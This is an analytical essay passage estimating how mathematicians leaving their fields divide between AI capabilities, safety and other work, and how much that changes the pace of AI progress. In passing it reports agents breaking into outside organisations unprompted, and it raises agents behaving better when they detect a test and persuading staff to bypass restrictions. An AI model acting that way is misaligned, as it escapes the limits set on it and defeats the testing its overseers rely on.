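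The researchers who leave universities for industry supply most of the useful effort, even at the earlier estimate of 50 effective researchers in their first three years. That estimate assumes nobody returns early. If 30 of the 100 return to universities at an even pace over five years, an average of 85 work in industry during that time.

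## Dividing the flow between AI capabilities, safety and other work

Jacob Tsimerman's new job is in OpenAI's safety division. Cohen reports that, besides measuring AI's progress, Tsimerman hopes to use mathematical verification methods to make sense of its decisions. If he built a program that could tell whether a model's reasoning is sound, it could serve both safety and capabilities. One team at OpenAI could use it to catch a model that hides a flawed argument, and another could use it to mark millions of practice problems automatically, so that the next model learns to reason better.

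Another difficulty with safety jobs inside such a company is that the company can reassign its other staff. Suppose it needs 20 people to test each model before release, and five new safety researchers join the 20 it already has. If the company then moves five of the original testers to help build the next model, its safety team stays the same size and its capabilities team grows by five.

### A rule for sorting

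One workable rule classifies work by what would change first if it succeeded, regardless of the researcher's motive or job title. If models could do more, it is capabilities research. If models behaved more as intended, or people could better detect and limit the harm when they don't, it is safety research. If neither would change, the work belongs under "elsewhere".

Some work would advance both safety and capabilities. The simplest treatment is to count half of those hours toward each, then recalculate the totals twice, first with all of those hours counted as safety and then with all of them counted as capabilities. If 20 researchers do safety work and half of it would also improve models directly, 15 count toward safety and 5 toward capabilities. The range for safety is 10 to 20.

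The rule works badly when outsiders can't see who uses a result. Tsimerman's imaginary program counts as safety or capabilities depending on which team uses it first, and OpenAI doesn't have to publish which team that was. The rule also classifies only the newcomer's own work, so it misses the five testers who changed jobs. To include them, someone would have to compare the whole safety team before and after the hiring.

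### Where the people in the news went

Tsimerman is the clearest case of a leading theorist moving into safety. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity. According to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (Nichols, 2026), he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks a machine-learning laboratory is the best place to work on it. Unusually for someone about to join a leading AI company, he also welcomed an open letter in which employees of such companies asked for American infrastructure that could pause or slow AI development.

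Automation seems to have played a part too. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and Tsimerman was one of nine mathematicians who checked the result. According to 虎嗅网's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said he had tried the same idea and given up because it took too long. The report should be read with some caution because it conflicts with other sources on two points. It calls him Canada's first Fields medallist, while Nichols calls him the second, and it says he has stopped taking doctoral students, while Cohen says he turned away only those who weren't engaging with AI.

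**The AlphaFold researchers** scattered more widely. In July the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had broken up the team behind the protein-structure program. Most of the original authors had changed teams within the past year, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report. Some went to projects built around Google's Gemini models, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company with the same parent. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company.

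DeepMind's account of the change is not quite consistent. Pushmeet Kohli, who runs its science programme, told the *Financial Times* that a nine-year strategy of building each project around one scientific goal had changed. 爱范儿 reports that he later said the science team had widened its work without changing direction. According to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, a spokesperson said many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

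John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won, was not surprised. DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and passed it, so he thought it natural to ask, "What's the next mission?" A theorist whose main conjecture AI has just proved is in a similar position, except that the AlphaFold team solved the problem themselves and their employer had other work ready for them.

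John Jumper is hard to classify. Early in 2026 he and his colleague Jonas Adler joined Code Strike, a Google capabilities research team set up to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. In June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, went too. 听雨 (2026), in *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将*, notes that he gave no reason and that Anthropic did not disclose his role. His recent work suggests he will work on coding, but Anthropic has also been investing heavily in the life sciences, so he could return to biology. Singh (2026), in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, presents the move as part of a talent war between companies, which describes the demand for him but not what he will do.

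**The economists** are easier to classify. Tiku reports that Chad Jones and Anton Korinek joined Anthropic and Alexander Imas joined Google. Anthropic's economics team studies how AI affects people, firms and economies and publishes the results for policymakers, according to the company's *Economics* page. Under the rule, this counts as other work, because a better estimate of job losses doesn't make models more capable or better behaved.

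Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, has described a project that is harder to classify. His team is testing whether the company can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, though he doesn't know whether this is possible, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). If it is, the economists would influence which abilities Anthropic builds. Their work might prevent a great deal of harm, but it isn't safety research by the definition used here, because a model that replaces a clerk is behaving as its maker intended. A broader definition of safety would include the project.

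Jeff Dean, long one of Google's most senior engineers, founded Discovery Loop in August with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. The name refers to the loop of proposing an experiment, running it, examining the result and trying again. According to its website, Discovery Loop will first automate machine-learning research, use the results to improve its own systems, and then turn to problems such as better medicines, cheaper solar power and clean water. Judged by what it would change first, this is clearly capabilities work. Even a chemist who joined because of the medicines would be doing capabilities research at first.

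Ken Ono, a leading number theorist, left a tenured chair at the University of Virginia in December 2025 to become founding mathematician at Axiom Math, an AI company started by one of his students. 虎嗅网 presents his move as part of a wider movement of mathematicians into AI. If the aim is a system that proves more theorems, the work is capabilities research, although Ono may reasonably feel that he is still doing mathematics.

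Other mathematicians are staying in the field. Terence Tao, probably the best-known of them, told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that Tao advised his colleagues to step back and ask why they do mathematics. One of the new Fields medallists had already said he would carry on with partial differential equations.

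| Case | Destination | Clear change of field? |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimerman | Safety, with possible uses in capabilities | Yes |
| AlphaFold authors who stayed within Google's group | Capabilities and elsewhere | Some of them |
| Jumper at Google, early 2026 | Capabilities | Yes |
| Jumper at Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jones, Korinek and Imas | Elsewhere | No |
| Dean and his co-founders | Capabilities | No |
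| Ono | Capabilities | Partly |
| Tao and the medallist who carries on | Elsewhere | No |

Only Tsimerman is clearly a theorist who has left his old subject for AI safety. The Discovery Loop founders had worked on AI for years, and the three economists had already published on its effects. This table therefore can't support a meaningful percentage split.

### Why news reports give the wrong proportions

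Even a much longer list of famous names would mislead, because reporters hear about some kinds of move more often than others. A Fields medallist who joins OpenAI makes headlines around the world. One who takes up mathematical biology may appear only in a university newsletter, and one who gives up research may not announce it publicly.

Suppose 20 leading theorists join AI companies and 200 move to other work. Reporters cover half of the first group and one in fifty of the second, so the public reads about ten people who joined AI companies and four who didn't. AI companies attracted 9% of those who moved, but 71% of those the public reads about.

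It is harder to predict whether the bias favors safety or capabilities. A mathematician who is terrified of AI and joins an AI company makes a better story than one who joins to improve a coding tool, which should make safety look more popular than it is. But companies have reason to announce famous recruits in any role, and sometimes, as with Jumper, they don't say what the role is.

The fairest way to measure the split is to start with a list of people drawn up before anyone knew where they would go. For example, a researcher could take everyone who spoke at a mathematics congress in 2022 and find out what each of them is working on in 2028. The list of AlphaFold authors comes close to this, since it included people whose next job did not interest the press. DeepMind did not name safety among their destinations, although some of the Gemini work could include it. But they were specialists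 in machine learning and proteins, and one employer decided where most of them could go.

### How large the two fields are

How much a few newcomers matter depends on the size of the area they join, which is hard to measure. *The Atlantic*'s count of professors at AI companies doesn't separate them by the work they do. Company staff lists have the same problem, because an engineer who runs the computers may support both safety experiments and the training of new models. Anyone who counts safety researchers also has to decide every borderline case above, and could probably double the total by counting generously.

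Money is a little easier to follow, at least for new companies. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced on 2 December that Discovery Loop, which had 43 staff, had raised $1.2 billion. That is about $28 million per employee, most of which will presumably pay for computing. Assuming a safety researcher with a modest computing budget costs $500,000 a year, $1.2 billion would support 480 of them for five years.

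Tsimerman may also influence the split by helping other mathematicians switch to AI. 虎嗅网 reports that he is compiling a list of resources for them. A reading list costs almost nothing to produce, but the earlier estimate of 1,000 hours of study suggests that it would do little alone. A programme that paid theorists for six months and gave each an experienced partner would help much more, and its organisers could choose which problems the theorists learned about first.

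### Why most might choose capabilities

AI companies have had a stronger reason to want mathematicians in 2026, because solving famous problems can show investors that their models are improving. A proof is either right or wrong, so investors don't have to trust the company's own judgement. Howlett reports that several companies have made mathematics their top priority. They need people who can choose impressive problems, tell a deep proof from a trivial one and write new exercises for training, and leading theorists are unusually good at all three.

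Capabilities work also gives a theorist quick results. In pure mathematics, it may take five years to learn whether an approach works, and colleagues may take another two to check the proof. A researcher who changes how a model learns can see its score the next day. Some people greatly enjoy this quick feedback, and it lets an employer see a newcomer's progress when deciding on a bonus. Given these advantages and the higher pay and computing power described earlier, a theorist who has no strong view about AI's dangers has little reason to choose a safety team.

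Dean writes that thousands of people applied to Discovery Loop within 24 hours of its launch. The founders interviewed more than 400 in person. Three members of the team have won the ACM Prize in Computing, a major award for early- and mid-career computer scientists. If a company with no product can attract this much interest, established companies should have no trouble filling any post they open to theorists.

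But those numbers also show the weakness of the forecast. Thousands applied, and 43 people work there. Dean says the team is at least ten times as productive per person as others he has seen, by metrics he doesn't name. The company has run over 5,000 automated improvement loops, and its website describes a future in which a handful of people do research faster than today's massive teams. If it succeeds, capabilities research will need fewer people just as more theorists want to join, and even Fields medallists could find it very hard to get into the most capable AI companies.

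Demand for theorists may also be narrower than the publicity about mathematics suggests. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that companies would earn more by automating ordinary jobs than by building models that reason like Nobel laureates. A company that wants an agent to process insurance claims needs people who understand offices and software, and a number theorist has no special advantage in that work. The essay also argues that a shortage of computing power would limit what extra researchers could add. Its analysis used GPT-4.5, so it predates the proofs of 2026 and underestimates how much companies would value success in mathematics, but its point about where most of the revenue comes from still seems sound.

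### Why many might choose safety

Leading theorists who change subject now are doing so at a frightening time. In the weeks before Tsimerman's announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations without being told to, according to Nichols. Theorists also know from their own work how quickly AI has improved. Someone who has watched a model solve a problem they had failed to solve for years may take warnings about more powerful systems more seriously than someone who has only seen one write emails.

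They are able to act on that fear. The Fields medallists whom Borjas and Doran studied moved into unfamiliar areas even though it slowed them down, and a tenured professor with a prize can accept a lower salary more easily than a new graduate can. Such people may care more about being useful than about maximizing their pay.

Safety also needs a kind of argument that theorists are good at. Testing alone can't establish that an AI system is safe enough if it runs often. Suppose a company tests an agent 10,000 times and sees no dangerous action. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

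3 ÷ n

with 95% confidence. Here that is 3 in 10,000. If customers use the agent ten million times a day, it could still do something dangerous 3,000 times a day. Even that assumes the tests resemble real use, which fails if the agent behaves better when it detects a test. A proof could cover every case within its assumptions, including the ones nobody thought to try.

The difficulty for theorists in safety research is deciding what to prove. Nobody can define what it means for an agent to be harmless, or to have understood what its owner wanted, as exactly as mathematicians define a prime number. A theorist could prove that an agent's program never reads a particular file and miss that the agent had persuaded an employee to read it aloud. Much of safety research therefore consists of messy experiments on real models, where theorists start well behind the people who already do this work.

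Automation also weakens the argument. If AI can prove most well-posed theorems, safety teams need help turning vague worries into statements that AI can prove, rather than a Fields medallist to prove them. Tsimerman may be very good at that, but his medal is mainly evidence that he can prove theorems. Nichols quotes a post by the machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni, who wrote that the appointment was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". The joke may be unfair, since a good project in this area needs someone who knows what a real proof looks like, but it is unclear whether OpenAI will find a use for what Tsimerman does best.

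Fear can also keep theorists away from AI companies, and not all mathematicians share Tsimerman's fear. 虎嗅网 contrasts him with Tao, who sees AI as a powerful assistant, and with Akshay Venkatesh, an earlier Fields medallist, who worries that mathematicians will lose their direct understanding of the subject. Venkatesh's worry is a better reason to stay in mathematics than to leave it.

### Why most might go elsewhere

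The best evidence for this forecast comes from earlier automation. Kinect's insiders and the structural biologists mostly moved to the nearest task that the new tool couldn't do, and physicists who changed topic went where they could reuse what they knew. For most theorists, AI research is not the nearest such task.

Biology still has many unsolved problems. Moult says AlphaFold "largely solved" one benchmark, but biologists still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. A theorist who can describe large, fluctuating systems might be useful there. Robotics and laboratory automation also offer problems that agents can't finish on a computer. Epoch AI judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job need abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one does. The rest involve work such as handling toxic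 materials and preparing tissue samples. If AI takes over the reasoning, these tasks may become the bottleneck, and people who can help with them will be in demand.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, make a more ambitious case for staying in science. They deliberately assume that AI already does the main work of science better than people, with fewer mistakes and less bias. They imagine an oracle that gives a correct answer to any question but no explanation. People would have a working vaccine, for example, but nobody could explain why it works or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

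They conclude that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world together and pass that understanding on. This requires a community that can explain a claim, challenge it, and keep the skills to work without any particular AI system. They value shared understanding for its own sake, because it lets a society notice when the systems it depends on go wrong, and because people can't really govern what they can't question. On this view, a theorist who studies an AI's proof until it makes sense, and then teaches it to students, is doing necessary work even if the AI would have found the next theorem sooner.

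One objection is that if AI working alone could cure a disease years earlier, people would die because of the insistence on human understanding. Heidari and Mohseni answer that doctors can use a treatment while scientists find out why it works, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. The scientific record would mark such a result as verified but not yet understood. They admit that money spent explaining old results can't be spent finding new ones.

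A second problem matters more for predicting what people will do. The argument shows that a community needs enough people who understand its subject, but not that any particular theorist has to be one of them. If one of 1,000 leaves for an AI company, the other 999 can still explain the proofs, and the same is true for the next person. Each departure does the community little harm, although losing 700 might be a disaster. The framework therefore gives a university or a government a good reason to pay people to stay, but gives an individual with an attractive offer a weaker reason to decline it.

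The forecast for biology and robotics also has a weak point, because a string theorist won't necessarily be good at laboratory work, however much of it there is. The researchers who built AlphaFold could move to enzymes and genomics because they already knew proteins and machine learning. A theorist without that background might find machine learning easier to enter than experimental biology, because agents can write the code but can't do the lab work. Some theorists will choose neither and leave research.

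Other work is very likely to be the largest destination for the 1,000 theorists as a whole, because it includes everyone who stays. It is probably the smallest for those who leave for an AI company, since these companies have fewer posts for economists and biologists than for people who improve models. Pay and the number of posts favour capabilities over safety. The main reason to expect a more even split is that leading theorists are less typical, and perhaps more frightened, than the AI specialists whose past choices make up the data.

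### What could shift the split

More money for safety would create posts, but larger grants alone may attract fewer theorists than funders hope. Myers found that biomedical scientists responded several times more strongly to a familiar topic than to money. A safety fund might therefore do better to describe its problems in the language of geometry or statistical physics than to raise the size of each grant. Funding could also bring in people who would otherwise have worked on capabilities. Each of them would add one person to safety, just as a number theorist would, and would also remove one from capabilities if the company left the post unfilled. But a company with thousands of applicants will usually hire someone else.

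**Access to models outside companies.** If outside researchers could study the most advanced models in depth, someone with Anca Dragan's aims could do safety research at a university. She would also be harder to reassign there than at a company, which can move a safety researcher to other work just as Google moved Jumper to coding. But outsiders with deep access could also learn how to make models more capable. Access would certainly change where people work, but it is less clear how it would affect their choice of research.

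**Required evaluations.** A law requiring independent tests before the release of a powerful model would create safety jobs that companies couldn't quietly cut. If five developers each needed 40 outside evaluators, there would be 200 posts, twice as many as the 100 theorists in the example. Theorists might not want them, though, if the work is running the same checks on every new model, which is routine and which AI may soon mostly do. The posts that suit a theorist involve inventing tests for dangers that nobody has measured, or working out how much a passed test proves.

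**Agreed limits on capability growth.** In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This could change the split more than any of the other measures, because progress on safety would determine how fast a company could advance. Suppose a company could reach the next limit in six months but needs twelve to develop the safeguards. It would pass the limit sooner by adding safety researchers but not by adding capabilities researchers, so it would have a commercial reason to hire safety researchers and pay them well.

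The details of such an agreement would matter a great deal. If companies measured capability in only one way, they could move their capabilities researchers to skills that the measure misses. If they judged their own safeguards, they might hire people to produce reassuring evidence. Every successful safety project would also bring the next, more capable model closer. This work would still count as safety research under the sorting rule, because better behaviour comes first, but the label would be less comforting given that the work also speeds up capabilities.

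### Two splits of the same 100 people

If, as before, 100 of the 1,000 theorists leave outright, and each is half as productive as an established researcher for the first three years, together they add the equivalent of 50 established researchers during that time. If pay and available posts decide where they go, 80% might go to capabilities, 10% to safety and 10% elsewhere. If concern about AI matters much more, the shares might be 40%, 40% and 20%.

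| Destination | Pay-led split | Mission-led split |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 50 × 0.8 = 40 | 50 × 0.4 = 20 |
| Safety | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 50 × 0.4 = 20 |
| Elsewhere | 50 × 0.1 = 5 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 |

"Elsewhere" covers people who leave their old field to work on a subject such as economics or biology, perhaps at an AI company. It doesn't include the 900 who stay.

The change of split halves the gain for capabilities and quadruples the gain for safety. How much each field grows depends on its size. This table assumes 1,000 safety researchers, which is a round number for the example and not a count, and tries three sizes for capabilities:

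| Capabilities researchers already there | Growth of capabilities, pay-led | Growth of capabilities, mission-led |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 8,000 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 20,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Safety grows by 0.5% under the pay-led split and by 2% under the mission-led one. Even when eight times as many movers choose capabilities, safety grows faster in percentage terms as long as the capabilities field is more than eight times as large as safety. Better headcounts would be useful because they could change the conclusion about which field gains more. The comparison also assumes that a theorist is half as productive in both fields. If theorists learn safety work more slowly because it has fewer experienced people to teach them, safety gains less.

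In the earlier calculation, up to 54 of the 100 people would have left within five years even without automation. They would presumably choose much as AI specialists did before, so they might follow the pay-led split. The other 46 leave because AI has changed their work, and some of them also because it has frightened them, so they might follow the mission-led split. Together, the two groups would add about 31 effective researchers to capabilities and 12 to safety. Automation causes only the moves of the 46, who would add about nine effective researchers to each field.

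Counting everyone who joins an AI company can therefore give a poor idea of what automation does. Most recruits might choose capabilities while those who join because of automation divide evenly. The reverse could also happen if frightened theorists stay away from AI companies and the additional recruits are mostly people who enjoyed working with the agents and want to build better ones. To find out, someone would have to ask theorists who have moved what they would have done if AI had not changed their field.

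## Working out the effect on the pace of progress

On the assumptions used so far, 100 theorists who leave for AI companies enlarge capabilities research by 0.4% or 0.8%, and safety research by 0.5% or 2%, depending on whether pay or mission draws them. Progress won't speed up by the same percentages, because research also needs routine labour and computing power. AI has made routine labour very cheap, but chips are still expensive, so the effect of each new person depends on whether routine labour or computing power limits the work.

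### When routine labour is plentiful

Let L be routine labour, such as coding and calculating, whether people or AI systems do it. Let H be elite direction, meaning the choice of problems and the judgement of results by the best researchers. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the earlier formula for combining two inputs becomes

output = 2LH ÷ (L + H)

When L and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling H raises it by a third, to 4/3. As L grows without limit, output approaches 2H, so doubling H doubles output. The table shows how much output rises when elite direction doubles.

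| Routine labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 41% | 46% |
| 10 | 83% | 41% | 21% |
| 100 | 98% | 41% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 41% | 0% |

Automation can therefore make elite people matter more. A laboratory head with one assistant has more ideas than the assistant can test, so a second head would add little. With 100 automated assistants, the laboratory runs out of good ideas before it runs out of capacity to test them, and a second head nearly doubles what it achieves. This holds only if the assistants can't direct themselves. If they can, elasticity of substitution is high, meaning the assistants can readily replace a head, and a second head hardly changes the total.

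OpenAI's October results in mathematics, most of which needed a single prompt, look more like the right-hand column. AI research may be closer to the left-hand one, but a theorist who moves into AI won't necessarily provide elite direction. Newcomers are often weakest at judging noisy experiments, so at first the extra value of good direction goes mainly to researchers who already know the field.

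### When computing power is fixed

AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments on chips. Suppose experiment compute stays fixed while all research labour, routine and elite, rises tenfold. The same formula applies, with labour and compute as the two inputs.

| Elasticity | Output after a tenfold rise in labour | Limit with unlimited labour | Gain from a further 1% of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
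| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 0.09% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | None | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4.3 times | None | 0.76% |

With more labour, researchers can make up for scarce compute by planning each experiment more carefully, stopping failing ones early, or trying ideas on a small model first. At an elasticity of 0.5, these savings soon run out and almost all researchers have to wait for chips.

Before the tenfold rise, an extra 1% of labour raises the pace of progress by 0.5% in all three cases. The elasticity matters only once the ratio of labour to compute has changed, so data from before AI agents are a poor guide to its value. The limit of 2 also depends on giving the two inputs equal weight. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is 1 divided by compute's weight, so it would be about 3.3 if compute had a weight of 30%.

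### What company spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee:

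ln(research compute per employee) = elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

From 27 company-years of data, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises sixfold at that elasticity and does not change at an elasticity of 0.

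But experiments also grew, because testing an idea on a near-frontier model, one close to the best available, takes more compute each time the best models get bigger. If a company's research compute and the compute for training its largest model both rise 100-fold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

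The data can't show which of these two answers is right. Whitfill and Wu did not have yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent one dollar on it for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

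The ratio itself is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The definitions differ, but the gap is very large. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive.

### What more labour has done, and might do

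Records of what researchers produce give a different view. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated what this did to their research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the simplest formula gives:

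8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much research per person

This result barely depends on how well code substitutes for other research work. If the elasticity is 0.5, researchers would have moved much of their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. Research output then rises 2.75 times. If the elasticity is 2, coding need only be 4.8 times as fast, and output rises 2.91 times. Kwa thinks an elasticity below 0.5 is implausible because it would require an even larger speed-up in coding. This is some of the most direct evidence on how routine labour combines with the rest of research, and it makes the most severe bottlenecks less likely, though it does not show whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

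The main weakness is that code is a poor measure of research. Agents may write more lines to do the same job, or produce programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If AI code is nearly twice as wordy, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling.

When researchers work faster, the company's overall progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb in which the pace of AI research depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. Under this rule, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research 1.77 times as fast if compute stays the same.

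In interviews, five researchers at leading AI companies were willing to guess about a much larger change, in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee and every copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. This would be a 900-fold rise in cognitive labour. The researchers expected experiment compute to become a bottleneck, and thought AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast.

With equal weights, a twofold speed-up corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 and a twentyfold one to about 0.93. So even the optimistic end of the range implies that labour and compute are complements, though only slightly. The researchers thought AI could catch subtle bugs, watch every experiment constantly and get more information from small runs. But some algorithms work only on large models, and small runs would not reveal that, however carefully they were done. Five guesses about a hypothetical workforce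 are weak evidence, but the researchers who made them had experience of waiting for experiments.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The most important recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

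Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. With models from all developers included, the estimate drops to 1.4. The index also covers well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI has warned that work whose results are hard to verify may not have sped up as much. METR deserves credit for disclosing the redactions and the fact that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

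Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, draws a striking conclusion from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the argument has three steps:

- Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
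- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and the elasticity is 1, labour must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
- Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, maybe 10 times in all.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's result. But such self-reports can be badly wrong. Kwa cites an earlier METR experiment in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had less experience with AI and used much weaker models.

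Cotra's numbers also provide a test of the bottleneck view. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour can at most double the pace at which algorithms improve, so a pace 2.5 or 3 times the old one would rule out that combination. But at the low end of METR's range, total progress is only 1.5 times as fast, and if AI caused 80% of the gain, AI alone would make progress 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress, AI would be making them improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. With the same weights and elasticity, that would take four to nine times the labour. METR's lower estimates are therefore compatible with a tight compute bottleneck, though its central estimate is hard to reconcile with one.

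### Will the acceleration continue?

The argument for much faster progress is that each improvement helps to produce the next. If AI triples what researchers get done this year, they will build better AI sooner, and that AI will help them even more. Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. Forecasters have also been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

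AI progress can speed up further progress without accelerating forever. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of people and chips stopped growing, each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, each point has made it about 9% more productive. As a rough illustration, 9/15 is 0.6, so an initial gain of 1 leads to a further gain of 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. If each gain led to a larger one, the total would grow without limit.

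Their calculation dates from September, before METR's assessment, and they say the 9% has been rising. The calculation relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could be far off, but it gives companies a number to track.

The acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 days of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 days to 55. Another tenfold improvement saves only 4.5 more days. An observer who saw only the first improvement would expect the savings to continue. Some processes also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

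Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, takes a position between the two sides. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he argues that the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because progress sped up although compute grew no faster than before. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, as labour grows further ahead of it. Even without a compounding effect, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

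More data may not settle the disagreement. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought together experts from companies, government and universities in July 2025. Its report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes four paths:

| Path | What happens |
|---|---|
| Explosion | AI automates ever more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next |
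| Fizzle | AI automates ever more of the research, but new ideas become too hard to find |
| Amdahl's law | The tasks AI can't do set the pace |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do |

These paths can look the same early on. A doubling of pace fits the start of an explosion, but it also fits Amdahl's law with a maximum speedup of three times. Toner and colleagues found that people on each side could explain away contrary evidence. For example, when models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, sceptics took it as a sign that the models' intelligence was limited, while others blamed poor software that somebody would soon fix.

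The theorists' effect on the pace of progress depends on how much a further 1% of human labour speeds it up. The evidence is consistent with anything from about 0.1%, if compute is already a tight bottleneck, to about 0.75%, if labour can easily replace compute. A value of 0.5% is a reasonable middle, close to the 0.55 in Kwa's rule of thumb.

### The last step for the 1,000 theorists

The example keeps the assumed totals of 5,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, since companies do not publish headcounts that could replace them. If progress rises half as fast as labour, the 100 movers have this effect in their first three years:

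| Split | Growth of capabilities labour | Faster capabilities progress | Growth of safety labour | Faster safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-led | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Mission-led | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2% | 1% |

Over a year, progress that is 0.4% faster saves about a day and a half, and progress that is 1% faster saves less than four days. Automation causes only part of this speedup, because in the earlier estimate 46 of the 100 people who left would have stayed without it. Those 46 add about nine effective researchers to each field, which speeds up progress in capabilities by about 0.09% and in safety by about 0.5%.

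These numbers are tiny compared with the other changes under way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If capabilities teams grew that fast, ordinary hiring would enlarge them by 0.8% in three or four days. METR's estimate of a 90% faster pace at Anthropic is more than 200 times the 0.4% that the theorists add under the pay-led split.

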